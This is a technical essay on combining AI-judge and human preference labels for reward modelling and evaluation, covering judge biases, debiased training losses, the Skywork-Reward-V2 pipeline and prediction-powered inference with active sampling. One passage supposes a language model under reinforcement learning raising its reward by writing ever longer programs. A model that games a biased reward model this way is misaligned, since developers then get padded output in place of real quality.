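The reward model can therefore find labels that don't fit the judge's usual pattern, but it is poor at finding the judge's systematic errors. Later rounds can correct these errors only if some human labels contradict them, but people mostly label low-margin pairs. RLTHF includes one check on high-margin pairs. Before the first round, users review a sample of them that makes up less than 0.1% of the dataset (under 161 pairs for HH-RLHF). This could reveal that the judge is applying the wrong criteria, but it would easily miss a bias that affects one pair in fifty.

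Buying more reviews from similar models doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that prefers a longer but worse answer and reviewers that approve the choice because they also favor length. In the paper's model, a reviewer approves a right label with probability σ(w) and a wrong one with probability σ(−w), where w measures the reviewer's skill. A shared bias of strength d toward the wrong label raises the probability of approving it to σ(−w + d).

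With w = 1, a reviewer approves 73% of right labels and 27% of wrong ones. If a shared bias with d = 2 favors a wrong label, the reviewer approves it with probability σ(1), or 73%, the same as for a right label without the bias. Ten reviews of this wrong label would typically produce about seven approvals and three rejections. A developer who started at 50% confidence in the label and treated the reviews as independent would end up 98% confident in it. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever d is greater than w, confidence in the wrong label, calculated this way, approaches 100% as reviews accumulate.

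A developer who allowed for a 30% chance of the bias would do better. Their confidence would settle at 70%, however many reviews they bought, because they would see the same approvals for a right label as for a wrong one that the bias favors. To find out whether the label is right, they would need a new label from a source that the bias affects differently. That could be a person, although people can favor longer answers too.

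A critic from another company can still repeat the judge's mistakes. When Rao and Callison-Burch had models grade answers against written criteria, language models repeated the most confident mistakes of Perplexity's Decider, a model similar to JEV, in 86.5% of their verdicts. The expected rate was 47.9% if the mistakes were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated these mistakes. A developer should therefore measure how often a critic catches the judge's errors, since the critic's overall accuracy doesn't show this.

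A reward model trained on other data is more likely to reveal the judge's biases than one trained on the judge's own labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check several public preference datasets. In a notable share of pairs, it scored the rejected output above the chosen one. These conflicts were common in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, and rarer in a dataset of code, where missing features and syntax errors are easier to see. The conflicts show which pairs to recheck, but not whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

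### Predictors trained on human labels

A predictor can learn the judge's biases if its training data includes human labels on pairs where those biases cause mistakes. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained such predictors for 50 open-weight judges. Each predictor is a probe, a small classifier that takes the judge's activations (the numbers the judge computes internally to reach its verdict) as input. The probe learns from human labels to predict which output people prefer, while the judge stays unchanged.

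On the deliberately misleading pairs in LLMBar, the judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders, while the probes matched them 84.6% of the time. Part of the probes' advantage comes from answer length, because the shorter answer is usually right on this benchmark. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the judges' activations contained some of the information needed for a better verdict, but their outputs didn't reflect it.

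The probes were also a better guide to which verdicts to trust. On LLMBar, the gap between the judge's probabilities for the two answers scored 0.431 on a measure of selective accuracy, which is below chance. The probe's confidence scored 0.39 higher. A router could accept labels where the probe is confident and escalate the rest.

The benefit depends heavily on the data. The "length alone" column below shows how often a simple classifier using only the lengths of the two answers matched the human labels.

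| Dataset | Length alone | Judge, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe adds almost nothing when length is a poor predictor of the human choice. On HH-RLHF, the only one of these four datasets made up of ordinary preferences, it did worse than asking the judge twice, with the two responses in each order. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that probes are worthwhile when length alone predicts at least 75% of the human labels, but this rule is based on only eight benchmarks.

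A developer can run the length test on a few hundred human-labeled pairs before building anything. The pairs should be a random sample, so that they include some of the judge's confident errors. Probes also need access to the judge's activations, so they can't be used on judges available only through another company's interface.

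## What mixed labels do to the model trained on them

The quality of the trained model depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many, because random errors partly cancel out in training and systematic ones don't. So the router that gets the most labels right doesn't necessarily produce the best model.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose people prefer output A to output B 80% of the time, and a judge reports human preferences but flips 20% of its labels at random. The judge then picks A 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75. With enough data, a reward model will still rank outputs in the right order as long as the judge flips fewer than half of the labels.

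We can compare this noisy judge with a biased one on 10,000 pairs, 8,000 from ordinary chats and 2,000 containing code. For simplicity, we assume every pair has a right answer. The biased judge is always right about chats, but on coding pairs it always picks the longer program, and the shorter program is better in 60% of them.

| | Noisy judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 80% | 88% |
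| Reward model's accuracy on chats | near 100% | near 100% |
| Reward model's accuracy on programs | near 100% | 40% |
| Reward model's overall accuracy | near 100% | 88% |

The biased judge's labels are more accurate but produce a worse reward model. The table assumes plenty of data and a reward model that can detect both quality and length. Reinforcement learning would then make the problem worse, because the language model could raise its score by writing longer and longer programs.

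Adding some human labels may not help. Suppose the developer replaces 1,000 of the biased judge's labels with correct human ones. Picking the pairs at random fixes about 120 of the 1,200 wrong labels. The other 1,080 still favor the longer program, so the reward model does too. If all 1,000 human labels go to coding pairs, they fix 600 wrong labels and leave 600, and the reward model can't identify the better program when it is the shorter one. Dropping the judge's remaining 1,000 coding labels would work better, because it leaves 9,000 pairs with no errors. This may partly explain why RLTHF gained so much more when it repeated human labels and dropped doubtful AI ones.

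Random errors are also easier to correct with a formula. *Robust DPO*, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, assumes that every label has the same known probability ε of being flipped, and replaces the usual loss with

[(1 − ε) × loss on the label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε).

On average, this equals the loss on the unflipped labels. The correction would not fix the biased judge's labels. Their overall error rate is 12%, but setting ε to 0.12 would still teach the model to prefer longer programs. Setting ε to 0.6 for the coding pairs would teach it to prefer the shorter program every time, which is wrong for 40% of those pairs.

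In practice, random label errors don't cancel out completely. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved a small model's average reward margin, and swapping 33% halved a larger model's. The models also came to rely more on length, with the correlation between length and score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, when the labels contained no information. A noisy judge can therefore give a reward model a length bias even if the judge has none itself.

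Systematic errors don't always do more damage than random ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%. Under what the paper calls systematic shift noise, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, possibly because a shift that affects all labels alike gives the model no false pattern to learn. The biased judge in the example does harm because its errors follow a visible feature of the outputs.

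Human labels can have systematic errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who share working conditions may be biased in the same direction on the same kinds of prompts. If that bias moves a preference from 50% to 53%, the reward model learns a score difference of 0.12 where there should be none. More labels from raters in the same conditions would only make the model fit that difference more closely.

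### Choosing a mixture for the whole dataset

A router that considers one item at a time can't account for the combined effect of labels. In the coding example, a few corrections change nothing, but several hundred more can reverse what the reward model learns. A router can instead compare whole mixtures of labels by how well a model would perform after training on them.

With 10,000 items and two possible sources for each label, there are 2^10,000 mixtures, so the developer has to predict how most of them would perform. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach for preference data with a method called HyPER. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), HyPER predicts how well reward models trained on candidate mixtures would perform and uses the predictions to choose which comparisons go to people.

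Ding and colleagues add that the HyPER experiments covered reward modeling and best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N outputs and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They did not cover training a language model with DPO or reinforcement learning. This gap matters because best-of-N can only choose among outputs the model writes. A reward model that slightly overvalues length will pick a longer output from the N, whereas reinforcement learning can train the model to write longer outputs than any in the dataset.

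Choosing by predicted performance also makes the choice of test important. If the developer tested the reward models only on chats, the biased judge's labels would look perfect.

Ding and colleagues trained language models on mixed labels, using synthetic preferences of fictional users. A small model, Qwen3-4B, predicted which of two responses each user would prefer, and three other models estimated where its predictions were most likely to be wrong. Based on these estimates, and giving some users priority over others, the router selected 20% of the comparisons and used the dataset's own labels for them. For the rest, it kept Qwen's probability, such as 0.7 for response A, instead of converting it to a definite choice.

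After DPO on this mixture, the model predicted preferences better than one trained only on AI labels. The improvement was 75–86% as large as it would have been with the dataset's labels for every comparison. When comparisons were chosen by Qwen's own uncertainty, the improvement was only 40–49% as large.

However, the advantage in label quality shrank during training. Ding and colleagues scored predicted preferences out of 100 based on their squared error. Before training, their mixed labels scored 3.2 to 3.4 points higher than labels from BAL-PM, an earlier method that looks for disagreement among models and for varied prompts. Models trained on the mixed labels scored only 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than models trained on BAL-PM's labels. Some shrinkage is natural, since the first score counts every purchased label as perfect and the second covers new comparisons. Still, a gain in label accuracy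 may not produce an equal gain in the trained model.

### A pipeline for 26 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger mixed dataset. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, nearly all with AI-written prompts or responses, and kept 26 million after checking the labels. The human labels mainly guide the AI judges and the filters, rather than replacing the judges' labels on selected items.

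Language models first describe a pair. They record the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference is, what a good answer needs, and a guideline for judging it. Annotators check these descriptions and decide which answer is better. They can use search engines and AI assistants, but they may not leave the decision to an AI. The pipeline then repeats three steps over eight rounds:

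1. The researchers train a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and test it on the human-verified ones.
2. They look for unverified pairs similar to those the reward model found difficult. A human-verified pair that the model got wrong brings in up to eight similar pairs. If the model gave the right answer with probability p, the limit is 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95.
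3. Several AI judges label the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in their prompt as examples, and the pipeline combines their votes.

These rounds produced about a million pairs. No human reviewed the remaining tens of millions. The pipeline kept an existing label if the reward model agreed with it and otherwise sent the pair to the AI judges. Another filter used a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

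The paper puts the number of fully human-verified pairs at under 500,000, but the actual number may be much lower. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, which is less than 0.5% of the final dataset.

In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million pairs without these checks did not improve on the reward model trained on the small starting set. But a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Systematic errors would explain why the unchecked pairs didn't help, but so would pairs with no clear winner, and the researchers found many of those too.

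The discarded pairs give better evidence of systematic errors. Adding pairs from the discarded 14 million to the training data with their labels reversed raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6, a gain that reversing purely random labels would not have produced.

The researchers ran an ablation on the first round to isolate the human contribution. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it 2.3 points above the starting model. Giving the AI judges similar human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using the judges without them, at little extra cost.

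A second ablation shows that much of the human contribution depends on what the annotators have to work with.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The AI-written descriptions as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of annotations covered a different set of pairs. Even before the annotation, models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labeling could be due to chance. A developer who pays for a quick human verdict on each pair shouldn't expect the gains of the full protocol.

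It is also unclear how much of the 3.2 points comes from human judgment. For objective pairs, AI models checked the responses before annotators read them "in general". In earlier experiments, people often adopted an AI's verdict when they saw it, so some of these human-verified labels may contain the AI's mistakes.

This also affects the paper's agreement rates. On objective pairs, AI judges alone matched the human-verified labels 75% of the time, people without AI tools 81%, and the full combination of judges, human curation and retrieved examples 93%. On subjective pairs, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. The full combination has an advantage because the labels it had to match came from a similar process.

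The pipeline doesn't send the most contested pairs to people. Annotators gave priority to objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. In early experiments, the researchers found that reward models trained on opposing preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as text formatting. That is a reason to keep unexplained disagreements out of the training data, but leaving them out also means the reward model learns little about them.

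The Skywork researchers also used the reward models in reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks when trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model and 34.4 when trained with the better of two older Skywork models. The complete dataset was therefore useful for training a language model, but this comparison doesn't measure how much of the gain came from the human labels.

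### Correcting the judge's bias during training

A developer can also keep the judge's labels and correct the training loss instead. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, call their version of this debiased DPO. It requires a set of pairs with both a human label and a judge label, and it calculates

corrected loss = average loss on the judge's labels − average of w × (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label),

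where the second average covers only the human-labeled pairs. The weight w adjusts for the possibility that a different model wrote the outputs in those pairs, and it equals 1 if the same model wrote both sets. The idea is the same as subtracting a judge's known bias from a win rate, except that the developer corrects the loss of every candidate model during training.

The coding example shows why this can work where mixing fails. Suppose the developer has 1,000 human labels on randomly chosen pairs and measures loss as the share of labels that a reward model contradicts.

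| Reward model | Loss on judge's labels | Loss on mixed labels | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers longer programs | 0% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Prefers better programs | 12% | 10.8% | 0% |

Training on the mixed labels would select the model that prefers longer programs. On the human-labeled pairs, this model agrees with all of the judge's labels but disagrees with about 12% of the human ones. The correction adds this difference of about 12 percentage points to the model's loss, so training selects the other model. Both methods use the same human labels, but the correction uses them to estimate the judge's errors across the whole dataset.

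The correction requires that the Bradley-Terry formula describe human preferences, that the model being trained be flexible enough to represent them, and that the human-labeled pairs be independent draws. Xia and colleagues leave adaptive selection to future work. So, as with a corrected win rate, the developer needs a separate random sample and can't just use the labels bought for the low-confidence items that a router selected.

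Xia and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. If the weights w are known, the bound is proportional to

√(v/N) + √(v × ν/n),

where N is the number of judge-labeled pairs, n is the number of human-labeled ones, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and v measures the complexity of the models considered. Reducing disagreement from 40% to 10% halves the second term, which has the same effect as collecting four times as many human labels. A better judge therefore makes each human label go further.

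In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues simulated the judge by flipping 40% of the labels at random, then restored the original labels on 20% of the pairs. The final test used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the judge and the larger Qwen3-30B in place of people. The table shows how often each trained model's output beat a comparison output that differs between tasks.

| Test | Mixed labels, ordinary DPO | Mixed labels, corrected | All reference labels | Share of gap closed |
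|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Reddit summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

Only the last row tests the correction on a real model's errors. The weak judge disagreed with the stronger one on 38% of pairs, close to the 40% in the simulations, but the correction closed much less of the gap. The dialogue tests differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that real errors are harder to correct.

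Xia and colleagues also omit two useful baselines from their comparisons. One is robust DPO, which was designed for random flips and might have done equally well in the first three tests. The other is ordinary DPO trained on the human-labeled 20% alone, so the results don't show how much the AI labels contributed. *ABC-Align* (2026), another method for correcting biased labels, uses a more suitable simulation. Its artificial judge scores outputs with the true formula plus a fixed error in one direction, whose size the researchers can adjust.

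Xia and colleagues' other method, debiased identity preference optimization, directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's outputs to a reference model's, then subtracts the judge's estimated bias. It doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula, but it requires new outputs and new judge calls throughout training. In a summarization test where one AI model was the judge and another stood in for people, the method raised the win rate only from 77.6% to 79.0%, while training on all the stand-in's labels gave 84.3%. Giving the stand-in's labels extra weight raised the win rate to 82.4%.

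Correcting AI labels may help some users more than the average suggests. When Ding and colleagues used the purchased labels to correct the remaining AI labels, the model's performance barely changed on average but improved for the tenth of users whose preferences it predicted worst.

### Splitting the budget between kinds of human input

The human share of the budget can itself be a mixture. A person might give a full answer, such as a rating after careful investigation, or just say which of two AI answers is closer to the truth. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, worked out how to divide a budget between the two. If a comparison costs 1 and a full answer costs ρ, the developer can afford any combination for which

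ρ × full answers + comparisons ≤ budget.

Comparisons alone aren't enough if full answers contain information that comparisons lack. Suppose two AI models rate a message's politeness at 14 and 18 out of 25, and a person says that 14 is closer. The true rating could be 14 or 5. If both models rate messages too generously, no number of such comparisons will show by how much. Dong and colleagues proved that, in this situation, the variance of their estimate grows without limit as the share of full answers approaches zero.

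Comparisons can still be worth buying because they are cheap. When the developer assigns the two kinds of input at random, the best plan includes some comparisons if

ρ > information gained from a full answer / information gained from a comparison,

where both gains are on top of what the AI ratings already provide. If a full answer is four times as informative, the developer should buy some comparisons whenever it costs more than four times as much.

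Dong and colleagues tested this on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model provided the AI ratings. The goal was to estimate how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". When full answers cost 20 to 200 times as much as comparisons, buying both gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on full answers. The intervals still contained the reference value about 90% of the time, as intended. Using the requests' features and AI ratings to choose which ones to label narrowed the intervals further.

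The comparisons in this test came from the existing human ratings, so they always matched the full answers. Real annotators would sometimes pick the wrong AI rating, which would make comparisons less useful. Dong and colleagues also designed their rule for estimating a quantity, and the best split for training a reward model could differ.

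## Dividing a budget when the aim is measurement

When the goal is to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer model A to model B, the developer can use human labels to measure the AI judge's bias and then subtract it. Deciding how many human labels to buy and which items they should cover is harder.

Human labels alone often leave the average too uncertain to be useful. On Chatbot Arena's math leaderboard in October 2026, for example, users' votes were consistent with the top model ranking anywhere from 1st to 29th (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*).

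Judge labels are plentiful, but their average can be badly wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge agreeing with people on 85% of items can put a model's score up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, such a judge could reverse the order of two models nearly 30 points apart.

### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label. The judge labels every item, people review a random sample, and

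estimate = judge's average over all items + average of (human label − judge's label) over the reviewed items.

A label is 1 if model A wins and 0 if model B wins. In the earlier example, correcting the judge with 500 human labels lowered its estimate of a new model's win rate over 10,000 prompts from 60% to 55%. If the judge and people disagree on 15% of items, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The average of the 500 human labels alone would have a margin of 4.4 points, and matching the 3.5-point margin without the judge would take about 800 human labels.

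The estimate improves because the difference between the two labels is zero wherever they agree, so the difference varies less than the human labels do. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the correction is right on average for a human sample of any size, as long as the sample is independent and random. A small sample only makes the estimate noisier.

Dorner and colleagues trace an equivalent method to 2018, when it made human labels only about 10% more efficient because the automatic metrics of the time were crude.

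### Why every item needs some chance of review

People don't have to review all items at the same rate. Let π be the probability that an item goes to a person. The developer gives each item the value

judge's label + (human label − judge's label)/π

if a person reviewed it, and the judge's label if not, then averages the values. Dividing by π is called inverse-probability weighting. An item with a 5% chance of review gets a weight of 20, because it stands in for about 19 similar items that nobody reviewed.

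With probability π, the item's value includes the correction divided by π, so on average it includes the full correction and equals the human label, however biased the judge is. This fails if π is zero, because the item then always has the judge's label, and corrections to other items can't replace the missing one.

A router that escalates only low-confidence items sets π to zero for all the others. Suppose a developer compares two models on 10,000 prompts, and the judge is confident on 8,000 of them. On those 8,000, the judge gives model A a win rate of 65%, while people would give it 60%. On the other 2,000, the judge gives model A 50%, while people would give it 40%. Model A's true win rate across all 10,000 prompts is 56%.

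| What the developer does with 2,000 human labels | Estimated win rate, on average |
|---|---|
| Ignores them and uses the judge's labels | 62% |
| Replaces the judge's labels on the 2,000 doubtful items | 60% |
| Reviews 5% of confident and 80% of doubtful items, without weights | 53% |
| Reviews the same items, with weights | 56% |

In the second row, the confident items keep their five-point error, and reviewing more of the doubtful items would not reveal it. In the third row, four-fifths of the reviews come from the doubtful items, so the developer subtracts nearly all of their ten-point error from everything.

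Researchers who annotate text sometimes concentrate on the items that are difficult for a model, and *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) simulates this by giving people only the items with the lowest model confidence. Dropping the doubtful items doesn't help either because, as Dorner and colleagues point out, abstentions can bias a comparison if a judge abstains more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

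Sargent and colleagues measured how much the weights matter when a leaderboard chooses which models to compare. They ranked ten language models using 10,000 comparisons with simulated human preferences from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model and another 30,000 prompts with only AI judges' scores. Nine times out of ten, the system compared two of the top five models at the time. Otherwise it picked a pair at random.

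The researchers then computed 90% confidence intervals for the score differences between all 45 pairs of models. With weights, even the least reliable interval contained the true difference in 88% of trials. Without weights, that figure fell to 40% for human labels alone and to 0% for ordinary prediction-powered inference. Under a rule that spread the comparisons almost evenly, the unweighted version reached 86%, so the unequal sampling caused the failure.

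Unequal sampling is still worthwhile when the developer accounts for it. In one test, sampling pairs at random correctly established which model was best in 38% of trials. Concentrating on the models that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding the judges' labels raised it to 74%.

### The best uniform review rate

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how much human review to buy at given prices. A higher review rate makes the correction more precise, but the developer can then afford fewer items. If every item has the same chance of review, the best rate is

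√(cost ratio × D/(V − D)).

V is the variance of the human labels, which is 0.25 when the two models win equally often. D is the expected squared difference between the human label and the judge's. When both labels are 0 or 1, D is the share of items on which they disagree. The rate rises with the cost ratio, because there is less reason to spread the reviews over many items when judge labels are expensive. It also rises with D, because a less accurate judge needs more correction.

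The formula applies only if D is less than V/(1 + cost ratio). Otherwise the best rate is 100%, and the developer might as well drop the judge.

Suppose V is 0.25, the cost ratio is 0.01 and the judge disagrees with people on 20% of items. The best rate is √(0.01 × 0.20/0.05), or 20%. To compare this with human labels alone, we multiply the cost per item by the variance per item:

(rate + cost ratio) × (V − D + D/rate) = 0.21 × 1.05 = 0.2205.

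The same calculation for human labels alone gives 1 × 0.25, so at equal cost the variance is about 12% lower with the judge. If the judge disagrees on only 10% of items, the best rate is about 8% and the variance is half that of human labels alone.

The next table shows what this means for a developer with $1,000 who pays $1 per human label and one cent per judge label.

| Disagreement | Best review rate | Items judged | Human labels | Variance compared with people alone | Margin of error |
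|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 3.1 points |
| 20% | 20% | 4,762 | 952 | 88% | 2.9 points |
| 10% | 8% | 10,911 | 891 | 50% | 2.2 points |
| 5% | 5% | 16,667 | 833 | 29% | 1.7 points |

Even with the best judge here, human labels take 83% of the money. Spending on human labels can be high even when the review rate is low, because the developer is also judging many more items. This requires a large supply of prompts and outputs, which Angelopoulos and colleagues assume never runs out. They leave fixed test sets to later work.

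An expensive judge can make the variance higher than it would be with people alone. One verdict from Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 12% as much as a 27-cent human label. At a cost ratio of 0.1 and 10% disagreement, the variance is 23% lower than with people alone. At 20% disagreement, the formula gives a review rate of 63%, but the variance is 7% higher, because the formula includes the cost of a judge verdict for every item, even when people review them all. A developer should therefore also calculate the variance if the whole budget went to human labels.

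### Reviewing some items more often

If the judge is less reliable on some items than on others, those items should have a higher chance of review. This is called active sampling. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed a version that still gives valid confidence intervals, but the developer had to fix the number of human labels in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to choose that number from the prices. Their best policy reviews an item with probability

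min(γ × √u, 1),

where u is the expected squared difference between the human and judge labels on that particular item. For labels of 0 or 1, u is the chance that they disagree. The factor γ sets the overall level of spending. If no item reaches the cap of 1, it equals √(cost ratio/(V − D)).

If an item has a chance u of disagreement and goes to a person with probability π, it adds u/π to the variance and π times the price of a human review to the expected cost. For a fixed budget, the total variance is lowest when π is proportional to √u, so an item with nine times the chance of disagreement should be three times as likely to go to a person.

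A probability can't exceed 1, so the policy also needs a cutoff. Every item whose √u is above the cutoff goes to people, and the developer recalculates γ for the others. A computer can find the best cutoff by trying a range of values, since there is no formula for it.

Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 2% of easy items and 18% of difficult ones, with equal numbers of each. Overall disagreement is 10%, so with V at 0.25 and a cost ratio of 0.01, people review 8% of all items under a uniform policy, which halves the variance compared with using people alone. Under the active policy, people review 3.7% of the easy items and 11% of the difficult ones. This reduces the variance to 41% of what people alone would give, about 18% lower than under the uniform policy. If the judge were equally reliable on every item, the two policies would be identical.

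Under this policy, contested items are among the most likely to go to people, whereas the rule for one item bought no human labels for them in the earlier worked example. When people are evenly split, any verdict has a 50% chance of disagreeing with a randomly chosen person, which makes u large. When the aim is measurement, a minority vote contributes to the average and isn't treated as a mistake.

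### Results on real data and the cold start

Either policy requires a developer to know V and D, and the active policy also requires u for every item. These quantities describe how people and the judge differ, so the developer can't know them before buying any human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two solutions to this cold-start problem.

The first was to borrow the settings from similar data. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using settings from comparisons between other models. The cheap judge was a small Gemma model that gave a probability g of a win, and g × (1 − g) was the estimate of u. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone. On a subset with only the items on which Gemma was most and least certain, it needed about 50%, but its advantage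 over uniform sampling was largest there.

However, the expensive rater in this test was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a person. Two language models probably agree with each other more than either agrees with people, so savings on human labels could be smaller. The target, a typical error of 5 points, was also loose. Reaching it takes at most 100 labels from the expensive rater (0.25/0.05²), so the policy saved the equivalent of about 60 at most. The policy saved a larger percentage for more precise estimates.

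The second solution was a burn-in, in which the expensive rater labels the first 200 items and the developer estimates the settings from those labels. The final estimate also includes them, so they aren't wasted. But 200 labels already bring the typical error down to 3.5 points or less, so a burn-in makes sense only for a developer who needs more precision than that.

The researchers also tested the policies, with a burn-in, on real human labels. People had marked whether a system's answers were correct and supported by the document it cited, and an older language model served as the judge. Both policies beat human labels alone, but by less than in the first test, and active sampling was only slightly better than uniform sampling. A policy that knew the judge's actual errors would often have done much better, so inaccurate estimates of u limited the gains.

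A poor estimate of u can produce extreme weights. Suppose the judge is confidently wrong about an item, so the policy gives it a 1% chance of review. If a person happens to review it, the correction has a weight of 100. In a test of 10,000 items, that one label moves the win rate by one percentage point. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows that such weights can make active sampling noisier than uniform sampling. Its method estimates how good the uncertainty scores are and sets review rates between the active and uniform ones accordingly. A simpler precaution is a minimum review rate for every item, which limits the largest weight and gives contested items a chance of review even when the judge labels them confidently.

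Newer judges may make active sampling more useful, because their stated confidence predicts their errors better. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses this kind of confidence to decide which items people should label. A developer would still need some human labels to check whether the confidence is calibrated, because the policy treats it as a probability.

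### How much a judge can save

The calculations so far give the judge's labels full weight. Power tuning multiplies them by a factor λ wherever they appear in the estimate, so that λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is still unbiased for any fixed λ. Dorner and colleagues give the best value as

λ = Cov(human, judge)/[(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)],

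where n is the number of human-labeled items and N the number with only a judge label. With this value, the judge can't make the estimate noisier than the human labels alone, although a developer who estimates λ from few labels loses some of that protection.

Tuning λ matters most for mediocre judges. Suppose the models are evenly matched, the judge disagrees with people on 20% of items, and its errors favor neither model. Compared with using the human labels alone, adding a very large number of judge labels reduces the variance by 20% at λ = 1 and by 36% at the best value, λ = 0.6.

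Dorner and colleagues then proved a limit for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. However many judge labels the developer buys, no unbiased method based on a random human sample can make n human labels worth more than

n/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. For evenly matched models and a judge whose errors are balanced, the limits are as follows.

| Judge's agreement with people | ρ² | One human label is worth at most |
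|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.3 labels |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1.6 labels |
| 85% | 0.49 | 2.0 labels |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.8 labels |
| 95% | 0.81 | 5.3 labels |

Their best-known result is that a judge can at most double the value of human labels. This holds if the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model under evaluation. The condition is meant for new models that are better than the judge. High agreement is weak evidence of a judge's quality when most of the answers are right. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that marks every answer as correct will agree with the true scores 90% of the time, but its labels will contain no information.

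Win rates near 50% usually don't meet this condition, because any useful judge agrees with people more than half the time. The limit of two then doesn't apply, but the general limit does. The table shows that a judge would still have to agree with people on more than 85% of items to halve the number of human labels.

Dorner and colleagues calculated savings from real data that were mostly smaller than the limit. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with expert labels, adding GPT-4 as a judge never made one human label worth two. On multiple-choice questions, judges made a human label worth more than two only when the flagship models of the time graded the far weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but a human label was still worth less than two when the judge was weaker than the model it graded.

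They also describe ways around the limit. Judging may be much easier than the task itself, or the developer may have enough data to train a specialized judge. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from two to four. The same mathematics applies when crowdworkers are the cheap source and experts are the expensive one.

A better judge also raises the limit on the value of a human label. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) trained a small correction to a judge's internal activations so that its ratings would vary as people's do. The correction raised the average rank correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's ratings and people's average scores from 0.449 to 0.579. If the ordinary correlation with individual human labels rose by the same amount, the limit would rise from 1.25 to 1.5. But training the correction requires human ratings, so it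 is worthwhile only if the developer reuses the judge.

Disagreement among people limits how many human labels an AI judge can save. Suppose two randomly chosen people agree on a share a of items, and the models are evenly matched overall. Even a judge that predicted exactly what share of people preferred each output would have a squared correlation of only 2a − 1 with individual labels. With that judge's help, one human label could be worth at most 1/(2 − 2a) labels used alone. If people agree 80% of the time, as the two annotators in the study by Banerjee and colleagues did on helpfulness, the limit is 2.5 labels. At the 60% agreement they had on summaries, it is 1.25, so the judge would save at most a fifth of the human labels.

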